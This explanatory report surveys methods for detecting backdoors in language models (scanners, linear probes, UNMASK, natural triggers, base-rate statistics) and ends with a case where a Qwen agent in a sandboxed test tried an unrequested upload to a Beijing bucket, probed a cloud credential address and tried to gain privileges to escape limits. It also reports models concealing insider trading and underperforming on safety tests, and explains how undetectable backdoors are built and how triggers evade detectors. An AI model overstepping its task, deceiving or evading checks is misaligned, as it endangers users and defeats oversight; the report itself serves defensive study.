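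Triggers without a fixed wording are also a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to users who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test didn't use the whole Microsoft scanner or its 510 settings, but it suggests that the scanner's first step can produce very little that the later steps can use.

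Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of this task, in which the investigator already knows the harmful behaviour and only has to find its trigger. Their triggers were meanings, such as the year being 2028, and they searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. If CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 did come from a backdoor, its trigger would probably be a meaning such as "the client is Tibetan", which current methods are weak at recovering.

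Microsoft describes its scanner as only one part of a defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model available only through its developer's service. Microsoft also hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound.

### Probes of internal activity

Another approach is to monitor the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes text. If a backdoored model's internal state differs when the trigger is present, the difference may show up in the activations before the model writes anything.

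A linear probe is a simple way to look for such a difference. One way to build a probe is to average the activations for two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction *d*, and the probe scores a new input by how far its activations *a* lie along it:

$$s = d \cdot a$$

In April 2024, Anthropic tried this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The contrasting texts were generic and mentioned neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. For example, the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The probes still separated inputs that would set off the backdoor from inputs that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 50%. The probes also worked well across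 several base models, triggers and training methods, and whether the planted behaviour was insecure code or insults.

The researchers attribute this to a large, easily read difference in the models' activations between inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that didn't. It is unclear whether a saboteur's backdoor would leave such a plain signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 study, tested probes on deception without a planted trigger. In situations where Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. This suggests that probes can work on more than planted sleeper agents, although detecting deception in general is different from detecting a backdoor.

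Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such techniques need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which an investigator normally doesn't have. This is a serious problem when using a probe to inspect a model before release, because the probe has nothing to detect without the trigger. It matters much less if the owner runs the probe on every request after release, because anyone who wants to use the backdoor must then supply the trigger. The warning might not come until the day of the attack, but could still come before the model's answer does any harm.

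An internal signal that clearly reveals a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily explain the backdoor's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop it, and activating some of them could cause it without the trigger. To show that a feature produces harmful behaviour, an investigator therefore has to change the feature and check whether the behaviour changes.

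### UNMASK and masked diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right, but masked diffusion models start with a fully hidden answer and fill in many positions at once. They can also predict a missing word anywhere in the prompt. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this ability in a detector called UNMASK, which checks each input for a trigger using the model's predicted word probabilities instead of its activations.

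UNMASK looks for words that strongly affect the answer but don't belong where they are. To measure influence, it hides one token of the prompt and checks how much the model's first predictions for the answer change. It averages the five positions that change most, since a trigger may affect only part of the answer. To measure how well the token fits, it compares two probabilities the model gives it, *m* when the whole prompt is hidden and *c* when the rest of the prompt is visible:

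$$\text{suspicion} = \text{influence} \times \frac{m}{m + c}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tokens each have an influence of 4. The rest of the prompt lowers the first token's probability from 0.002 to 0.0001, so the fraction is about 0.95 and the suspicion score is 3.8, which makes the token look like a trigger. The rest of the prompt raises the second token's probability from 0.01 to 0.4, so its score is only 0.1, and it is probably an important part of the question. The score for the whole input is the highest token score in the prompt.

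The owner sets the threshold with 50 clean prompts and needs no examples of an attack. For a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the third-highest score among the 50. UNMASK blocks any later input that scores higher and reports the most suspicious token. Each check took under a second, much less time than writing a full answer.

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected an average of 99.3% of inputs containing a trigger, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods they adapted. They also set the threshold using 50 clean prompts and tested UNMASK on new inputs, half of which contained a trigger. It classified 94% to 97% of these correctly.

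An attacker might choose a common word as the trigger so that it looks natural. Wang and colleagues tried "please", "given" and "function". "Given" appeared in 23% of ordinary coding requests and "function" in 15%, yet UNMASK caught every triggered input for each of the three words at a 5% false positive rate. However, the researchers added the words to the front of finished requests, where even a common word may look odd. A trigger that fits its sentence would be a harder test, because UNMASK gives little weight to words that the context predicts.

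UNMASK sometimes missed longer triggers. It hides one token at a time, so the rest of a phrase stays visible and can make the hidden token easier to predict. It caught every triggered input in 12 of 16 tests with triggers of one to three tokens, but its detection rate fell to 61% for one three-token phrase. UNMASK measures influence on the model's first predictions, so Wang and colleagues also trained a backdoor to have less of that influence. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6%. They tried this on only one type of backdoor in one model, so an attacker may find a better balance between evading UNMASK and keeping the backdoor effective.

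On models without a backdoor, UNMASK flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of inputs. Some false positives are almost inevitable because the threshold lies within the range of scores that clean prompts produce. A few false alarms may be acceptable when filtering requests, but Wang and colleagues also describe flagging the model as backdoored when an input is suspicious. That rule would be useless for judging models, because at a 5% false positive rate, a clean model has a more than 99% chance of at least one flagged input in 100 independent prompts. A flagged input is a reason to run other prompts with and without the suspected word before accusing anyone of planting a backdoor.

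### What each method needs and flags

The methods differ in the access they require and in the kind of result they give:

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors covered | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean examples | Small, fixed triggers that send inputs to one class of a classifier | The model and target class, with a reconstructed trigger |
| Weight analysis | Weights, preferably with a reference set of other models | Those that leave a statistical trace in the weights, mostly in smaller models | The model |
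| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | Fixed text triggers learned from training examples, especially those with a fixed reply | The model, with candidate triggers |
| Linear probes | Activations while the model runs | Sleeper agents that write insecure code or insult the user, in Anthropic's tests | The input |
| UNMASK | The running model, its predicted probabilities and about 50 clean prompts | Triggers of one to three tokens in masked diffusion models, in the published tests | The input and the suspected trigger token |

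## What a positive or a clean scan proves

Microsoft tested its scanner on 13 clean models, too few to show how often it would wrongly flag one as backdoored. Other researchers searched for triggers in models that nobody had tampered with and found many.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) systematically studied natural backdoors in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They reasoned that developers sometimes plant vulnerabilities in ordinary software, but many others arise from human error, and the same might be true of backdoors. They took 20 kinds of planted backdoor from the research literature and searched for natural counterparts in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet.

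Their definition of a backdoor vulnerability has four conditions, none of which concerns where the weakness came from. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs. Some change to an input must make the model put it in a wrong class that the attacker chose, and the same change must work on most inputs of the class under attack. A person must still classify the changed input as before.

All 56 models had at least one natural backdoor. In the image classifier VGG16, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, under 1% of the picture, caused 94% of 50,000 test pictures to be assigned to a single class. A planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison had about five times the area. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the result for 90% of test reviews, perhaps because of the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

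Detectors built to find natural backdoors found 315 in total, while existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. Someone checking whether the models are safe would count those 65 as correct detections and the rest as misses, but someone checking whether anybody sabotaged the models would count all 65 as false alarms.

Chen and colleagues did a similar search in code models, using a trigger-inversion tool called EliBadCode to look for variable and function names that would change a model's output. The search covered 44 combinations of model, task and target output, across four tasks: defect detection, code search, code summarisation and code repair. In one case, renaming a variable to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made the model CodeBERT classify defective code as sound. An investigator who found that string in a suspect model could easily take it for a trigger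 that someone had planted.

Their conclusion that natural backdoors are prevalent in code models is a little generous. In defect detection, the triggers worked on an average of 68% of samples for the model UniXcoder but only 6% for CodeT5. On the two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, triggers that made the model summarise code wrongly worked 5.4% and 7.1% of the time. Of the 38 combinations scored by success rate, only three were above 50%, so most of these triggers would fail the condition that a trigger must work on most inputs. (DeepSeek-Coder comes from a Chinese developer and StarCoder doesn't, and the two hardly differ.)

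The cause seems to be the training data. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the data was associated with the target output, and called a word biased if its association was more than three standard deviations above the average. Every trigger they checked contained at least one biased word. In code search, a trigger containing "filename" placed the affected code 31% of the way down the list of results on average. Without that word, it fell to 41%, while removing other words generally made little difference. Biased words on their own worked hardly better than random ones, so the model must have been reacting to particular combinations. Changing training settings such as the learning rate had little effect.

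Both planted and natural backdoors resemble universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that make a normal classifier misjudge almost any picture. Like natural backdoors, these weaknesses exist without anyone planting them. Tao and colleagues point out that such a perturbation has no particular target class and must be too faint to notice, whereas a backdoor trigger leads to a chosen result and can be plainly visible. Chen and colleagues distinguish them by cause. An attacker computes a perturbation to exploit the model's general sensitivity, while a natural trigger relies on a misleading pattern the model learned from clean data. With a planted backdoor, somebody created that pattern. This distinction is hard to apply to a real finding, because an inversion tool also computes its triggers, and the kind of weakness they exploit can't be identified from the resulting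 string.

### Clean models that fooled the TrojAI detectors

The TrojAI competitions show how often clean models mislead detectors. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The fifth round was among the worst, with 36 out of 252. The report calls these models candidates for "natural vulnerabilities" rather than "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model.

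Testers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory then looked for unusual similarities among these models by comparing them with 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round. These models tended to have had more adversarial training, which here meant training on deliberately distorted inputs. In the fifth round, half of them had also been trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. Reese and colleagues leave open whether that dataset gave the models natural triggers or the detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar data.

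In a more direct experiment, the testers searched clean and backdoored traffic-sign models from the eleventh round for small patches that acted like triggers. On clean models, the patches were less reliable than the planted triggers, which the testers had designed to work almost every time. On backdoored models, the search often rediscovered the planted backdoor. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time and started from a sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong answer as that trigger.

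Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the competition's results. This may be true of the eleventh round, but only one of its 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by half the teams. It was therefore a poor round to study for the cause of false alarms in another round, where half the teams wrongly flagged one clean model in seven.

Hardly anyone has studied the problem in large language models. The TrojAI report has a section on natural trojans in these models, but the experiments in that section cover only planted triggers. As a result, little is known about how often a scanner would wrongly flag normal language models.

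### Can the trigger itself reveal its origin?

Planted triggers are often stronger than natural ones. When Chen and colleagues planted two known types of backdoor in code models, the triggers worked nearly 100% of the time in defect detection. In the last of CodeBERT's 12 layers, a planted trigger moved the internal representation of the code by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for a natural trigger. Inputs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while those with a natural trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary code.

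This might eventually become a useful test, but the evidence for it comes from one small model. The difference in strength is not dependable either, since the natural patch in VGG16 worked 94% of the time, and a saboteur can deliberately make a planted trigger unreliable. A recovered trigger therefore proves that the model has a weakness, but not that anyone planted it.

The model's owner can often repair the weakness without knowing its origin. Tao and colleagues removed the natural backdoors they studied by retraining the models, which lowered accuracy by less than 2%. In UniXcoder, a code model, training against the recovered triggers reduced their success rate from 68% to about 1%. But this kind of repair covers only the triggers that somebody has found.

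### The odds after an alarm

Even a good scanner will mostly flag clean models if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. These rates are only illustrative. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
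| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The scanner flags 2,088 models, of which 90 have a backdoor, so the chance that a flagged model has one is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.3\%$$

The alarm is still informative. Its likelihood ratio is 45 (0.90 / 0.02), and it raises the probability of a backdoor about 43-fold. That would justify keeping the model away from sensitive work while somebody investigates, but not accusing the developer, since more than 95% of such accusations would be wrong.

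The chance that a flagged model is backdoored depends heavily on the scanner's false positive rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean models, that chance would be 47%. If it wrongly flagged 10%, the chance would be under 1%. The starting probability also matters. If an investigator had good independent reasons to put the chance of a backdoor at 10% before scanning, a positive result from the original scanner would raise it to 83%.

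If a second scanner had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, alarms from both would raise the chance of a backdoor to about 67%. The actual increase will usually be smaller, because a natural trigger that sets off one scanner may well set off another, and the TrojAI models that several teams misclassified tended to have similar training. Detectors still differ in some of their mistakes. In the two rounds where Reese and colleagues combined several teams' detectors, the combination did better than any one team's detectors. How much a second alarm adds has to be measured on clean models.

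A clean scan looks much more conclusive than a positive one. Of the 97,912 models that the scanner passes, only ten have a backdoor, so the probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800. The lower figure assumes that the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors in the models it scans, but researchers can measure that rate only for the kinds of backdoor they test.

Suppose half of all backdoors have triggers the scanner cannot recognise, such as the meaning of a request, and it flags models with these backdoors no more often than clean ones. It would then miss 54 of the 100 backdoored models, and a clean scan would lower the probability of a backdoor only to about 1 in 1,800. An accurate report of a clean scan would state that the scanner found no backdoor of the types it can detect, and list those types.

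### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better scanners would miss fewer backdoors, but some backdoors are provably undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter an application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

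Their first result covers any model, provided that the tester can only send it inputs and read the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The saboteur adds a check to the model that treats part of every input as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid one, so the model behaves normally. When the saboteur signs an input, the check sets the output instead.

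A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Seeing the weights would not help the tester find a trigger, but it might reveal that the model contains a signature check, since this construction is not designed to hide it.

The second result is stronger but much narrower. It covers testers who can see the whole model and its training data, and it applies to two simple kinds of network. One of them sorts inputs into two classes with the rule

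$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer picks the numbers *g* and *b* at random and learns only the weights *w*. The saboteur follows the same procedure on the same data but replaces the random numbers with others that look random and share a hidden pattern. For a secret key *k*, every product *g<sub>i</sub>* · *k* is close to one half, ignoring whole numbers. Adding *k* to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, and because

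$$\cos\big(2\pi(t + \tfrac{1}{2})\big) = -\cos(2\pi t)$$

every term changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer.

Detecting the hidden pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers already rely on these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other network has one layer of hidden units with random weights, and its proof relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data (the "sparse PCA" and "planted clique" problems). In both cases, the bank could watch the company train the right model on the right data and still receive a model with a backdoor, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

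Neither of these networks is much like a modern language model. Their first layer keeps its random numbers, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer of a language model many times. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their second theorem therefore doesn't prove that a language model's weights could hide a backdoor from every feasible inspection, though nobody has proved that they couldn't.

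The signature construction should carry over more easily, at least in principle. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also shows how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged, so a customer could not count on training the signature check away. But a saboteur would need control of the finished network to add the check, and someone who can only slip documents into the training data doesn't have that control.

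### What a saboteur gives up by poisoning data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a saboteur who has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers and teaches it to a model only through labelled examples. The paper proves that if training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any feasible method to learn, the saboteur can't teach it to the model. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't change this.

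Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched the theory. The saboteur's success and the defender's reconstruction both improved with more examples when the secret rule was easy, but neither did better than chance with a cryptographically hard rule of the same form.

This proof is of limited help to an investigator because the defender in it already has inputs that set off the backdoor. Someone scanning a model for the first time has none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result would be most useful after an attack, when logs contain real triggers and the defender wants to block new ones. It doesn't apply to a saboteur who edits the weights directly, as Microsoft's researchers did.

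*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines more generally which kinds of function can be defended against backdoors. It assumes that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker cannot pick a convenient one. With unlimited computing power, defence would be exactly as hard as learning, which means working out a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of function rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can feasibly work out how.

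Large neural networks are probably rich enough for that. The impossibility result shows that someone free to choose the function could make an obfuscated model, not that the models people download are obfuscated. Kaneko notes that an attacker who poisons data never has that freedom. The theorems therefore rule out a scanner that works against every possible saboteur, but not scanners that catch saboteurs who poison data or use known techniques.

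### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make any backdoor harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is sometimes provably possible, even for undetectable backdoors and without access to the model's weights. The method draws on random self-reducibility, a property of problems where the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for other, random inputs.

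A simple case is a function *f* for which *f*(*x* + *y*) always equals *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). An owner who wants the answer for *x*, but fears that *x* contains a trigger, can choose a random *r* and calculate

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

The model receives two inputs that each look random instead of *x* itself, and a random input is very unlikely to contain the trigger. The owner gets the right answer without learning whether there was a backdoor.

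The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the saboteur doesn't control. A request for secure code has no known structure of this kind. A user can't ask a language model for two random programs and subtract one from the other to get the program they wanted.

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposes the cruder defence of adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the answers. This can disable a trigger that is small compared with the noise, but a saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger one. It also suits numbers and pictures better than text, where even a small change can turn one word into another. For models in general, Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a known trojan without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem.

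### What to check after an alarm

In the base-rate example, a flagged model had about a 4% chance of containing a backdoor. Follow-up evidence would raise that to 50% only if it were about 22 times as likely with a planted backdoor as without one. Rerunning the scanner on the same model won't provide such evidence. After confirming that the trigger works on new inputs, the investigator needs tests that should give different results for planted and natural triggers.

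One test is to try the trigger on other models. As with hijacking attacks, success on an unrelated model with different training data suggests a general weakness. Success on a related model is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers transferred best between models trained for the same task on the same dataset, but a backdoor planted in that dataset could spread in the same way. Success on a model that shares the dataset therefore suggests that the data is the cause, but doesn't show whether it was biased or poisoned.

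An earlier version of the suspect model can be more useful, because if the trigger already works on it, whoever made the later changes didn't introduce the trigger.

A trigger that works on only one model may still be natural, so failure to transfer is weaker evidence than success. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5 and found natural triggers in the imitation. One of them worked on GPT-3.5 itself 12% of the time, and two others never worked on it.

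The investigator should also check how specific the trigger is, for example by excluding its words and searching again, as the scanner ScanNBT does. On a normally trained CodeBERT, repeated searches found different triggers with broadly similar success rates. Many triggers that work about equally well suggest a general weakness, as many jailbreaks do, while a trigger that works every time when the next best works on a tenth of inputs looks much more like something planted.

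Removing or replacing the trigger's words one at a time also helps. If the effect depends on a word like "filename", and that word appears unusually often with the same output across thousands of ordinary training files, the investigator has found an innocent explanation. If the association comes from a few hundred near-identical documents, poisoning is more likely. A phrase that stops working after any small change is also suspicious, though fragments of a planted trigger sometimes work too.

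Finally, the investigator should ask what an attacker would gain from the behaviour. Most attackers would gain far more from making a model insert the same exploitable flaw into every program than from turning a good film review into a bad one. But the answer can mislead an investigator about whether the behaviour was planted. The variable name that made CodeBERT overlook defective code would be useful to someone hiding a flaw, though nobody planted it. Researchers have also deliberately planted backdoors that only produce gibberish or insults.

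How detailed the behaviour is probably matters more than how useful it is. Bias in clean data can easily push a model towards an answer it already gives in other cases, such as "not defective", but it is very unlikely to teach a model to write code that connects to one otherwise unknown server whenever the trigger appears. If a model did that, and versions from before a certain change did not, the investigator would have good evidence that somebody planted the behaviour and would know which period to investigate.

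## The Qwen upload attempt of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses and governments, announced that a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a small file to a storage address in Beijing that nobody had mentioned. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, this happened during a security test, just after the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The behavior is closer to what most people imagine a backdoor to be than most findings about Chinese models are.

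Alibaba had released the model's weights in August. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes the model as an early preview of the design behind Qwen4, Alibaba's next generation, and says it has 125 billion parameters, of which only 6 billion are active at once. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, counts more than three million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

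### What the model did

The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on the work of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs it. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and read the settings the machine uses to look up internet addresses. It then tried to upload a test string to a "bucket" (a named storage area) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and to check whether the upload had worked.

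The model couldn't have attempted the upload without tools. Bartlett (2026) explains in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can* that a file of weights cannot open a network connection. The agent software opens the connection when it runs the model's text as a command. Someone who only chats with the same model on a laptop does not face this risk.

Cohere ran the agent in a sandbox, a test environment with no internet access, so the request failed and nothing left the machine. The upload would have revealed little even if it had succeeded. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) notes that the command contained a fixed test string and none of the file names or network settings the model had just looked up. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

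Cohere says it saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model, so a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could see up to 100 such attempts. This assumes that ordinary work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did, which nobody has checked. The estimate is also uncertain if it rests on a single event, and Cohere has published only one trace, the record of what the model wrote and did. One event in 100,000 calls would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 18,000, or between 3 and 560 attempts a week for the same service.

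### Finishing the model's sentence

To find out what had caused the model's behavior, Cohere gave it the beginning of the command it had been recorded writing and let it complete the rest, hundreds of times. Constantin reports that in 23% to 36% of these completions, the model tried to access the address 169.254.169.254, where servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft get their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to obtain credentials, although its sandbox contained none.

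Cohere then added the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

Most of the second increase follows from the first. A command to save a download needs an address to download from, so the model supplied one. Before the change, watchlist hosts appeared in about 12.5% of the completions that had any web address (0.5 divided by 4), and afterwards they appeared in 25% (23 divided by 92). The option made the model about 23 times as likely to write an address, but only about twice as likely to use a watchlist host when it did. The doubling is uncertain, since 0.5% of a few hundred completions is one or two cases.

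Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* compares the model in these experiments to an advanced autocomplete that had processed thousands of routine network commands in training and sometimes filled in Alibaba's addresses. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without any steering.

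Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different quantities. The probability of an unprompted attempt is a product:

$$P(\text{suspicious request}) = P(\text{starts a network command}) \times P(\text{suspicious address} \mid \text{command started})$$

Cohere supplied the start of the command, which set the first factor to 1, so it measured only the second. Suppose the second factor were a quarter and the whole product 1 in 100,000. The first would then be 1 in 25,000, and it matters most for estimating how often the model will do this unasked. The objection therefore rules out the large percentages as measures of danger, but it doesn't apply to the original attempt.

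In a separate test without a network, the model tried to create a RAM disk (temporary storage in the machine's memory) without administrator rights. When the system blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to try to give itself those rights inside an isolated part of the system. This behavior is a good reason to restrict an agent, but it isn't evidence of involvement by Beijing. The Indian Express reports that Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's own models can also get "really creative" about breaking out of their sandboxes, so Qwen is evidently not the only model prone to going beyond its task.

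### The released trace and Check Point's replays

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the trace on Hugging Face, with the exact tokens and a script for repeating the completions. According to Cornelißen, the trace stops before the result of the upload command. The script only has the model continue the text from just before the web address, and doesn't run any commands.

UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one researcher who had been sceptical of Cohere's claims reviewed this material and was persuaded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no confirmation of a backdoor or of deliberate concealment by the model. That is a fair reading of the trace, but a record of a single run could hardly have provided such confirmation. It would look much the same whether the command came from an accident of training or from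 somebody's design.

Check Point, an Israeli security company, published a more informative follow-up on 29 October. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes its main experiment. Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to the end of the test string, just before the destination, and sampled 64 completions. These contained 52 different hosts, including some that looked like local machines and some that were not valid addresses.

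If each completion named one host, the most common host can have appeared at most 13 times, or in about 20% of completions, because the other 51 hosts must account for at least 51. A mechanism for sending files to one fixed place should have produced the same host much more often, at least if the recorded command was enough to trigger it.

Check Point also started the model from an earlier step, where it was checking whether the programs curl and wget were available. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. A purposeful mechanism would be unlikely to depend on the order of two program names, though a crude one might. The change also suggests that the percentages in all these experiments depend on the exact text the testers supplied.

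Check Point acknowledges that both of its experiments begin after the model has started to use a tool. They therefore share the main limitation of Cohere's completions. A real replication would repeatedly give the model the original task from the beginning and count the uploads. If uploads occur in 1 of every 100,000 runs, it would take about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which is probably why people have started partway through instead.

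### Residue, a planted mechanism or a test

According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere left open whether the attempt came from harmless remnants of training environments or a deliberate "call home" mechanism. Cohere believes nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say which explanation is right.

The first explanation is that the model learned the upload command in training. Developers train agents by placing a model in thousands of simulated workplaces and rewarding it when it finishes a task. If many of those workplaces stored files in Alibaba's cloud, the model would have practised uploading there, most likely with test strings. Very rarely, a command from that practice could surface in an unrelated task. In that case, nobody would have planted the behaviour, and Alibaba might not have known about it.

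On the second explanation, somebody, not necessarily at Alibaba, trained or edited the model to contact a server.

Several critics on X offered a third account, that the model was doing its job. Someone who writes detection rules for a living pointed out that an analyst may run a harmless version of an attack to see what it looks like before testing whether a rule catches it. Another security worker suggested that the model attempted the upload to inspect the resulting logs, and called this unnecessary and potentially unsafe but not necessarily malicious. Franzen had a good answer to this account, which was that the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by running the file, so an upload would have generated the wrong logs. Perhaps, as the AI researcher Adam Karvonen suggested, the talk of curl in the task only made a stray curl command more likely, which would make the third account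 a version of the first.

### How well each observation fits

The Beijing address, which made the headlines, hardly helps distinguish training residue from a planted mechanism. Alibaba presumably trains its models on its own cloud, so remnants of that training would contain its addresses. Even the diagram in Alibaba's public description of the model, which Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* reproduces, loads from Alibaba Cloud storage. A planted mechanism would also need a destination, and Alibaba's own cloud would be convenient, but a careful spy would avoid an address so easily traced to Alibaba. The likelihood ratio for planting over residue is probably close to 1, or a little below it.

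The choice of what to report also matters, because an investigator who looks through hundreds of thousands of calls will notice the one odd request that fits an existing fear. The story probably would not have spread far if Qwen had sent its test string to Amazon's storage service, and many of Cohere's critics remarked that nobody would suspect an American model of espionage for doing that. The AI developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a future Cohere model that pointed back to Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

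There is also some doubt about whether the bucket existed. After the announcement, an X user posted an error message from Alibaba Cloud, and Franzen sent his own request to the address and received the error "The specified bucket does not exist". This is modest evidence for residue, because a leftover or garbled name would often point to no bucket, while a working collection scheme would need a real one. However, an owner could have deleted the bucket as soon as the news broke. Finding a bucket of that name now would not mean much either, because anyone can usually register a name that nobody holds.

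The dummy content is harder to reconcile with theft. The model had just listed files and network settings, which a spy would want, but it sent none of that information. It sent a test string, which is common in training exercises and nearly worthless to a thief. A planted mechanism is still possible, since malware often checks its connection before sending anything valuable, and even an empty request identifies the sending machine to the receiving server, but this makes the explanation more elaborate. A planted mechanism could have sent many kinds of content, most of them more useful, so the test string is less likely under that explanation than under residue.

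Rarity fits residue easily. Under the planted explanation, it depends on what kind of mechanism somebody built. One possibility is a backdoor with a trigger in the prompt that works nearly every time, like those in most of the published experiments. The same prompt should then have set it off again, and it didn't. If such a trigger worked 95% of the time, one normal rerun would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so this version takes a heavy blow from a single result. (A trigger in something that changed between the runs, such as the time of day, would survive.)

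The other possibility is a mechanism that fires at random once in 100,000 calls. The rerun is not evidence against this, because it would almost certainly have produced a normal result even if the mechanism existed. With millions of downloads, such a mechanism could still reach many machines, and its owner could plausibly deny it. But the owner could not control when it fired or on whose machine. A spy might accept this in exchange for secrecy, although a test string sent from a random computer seems to be of little use.

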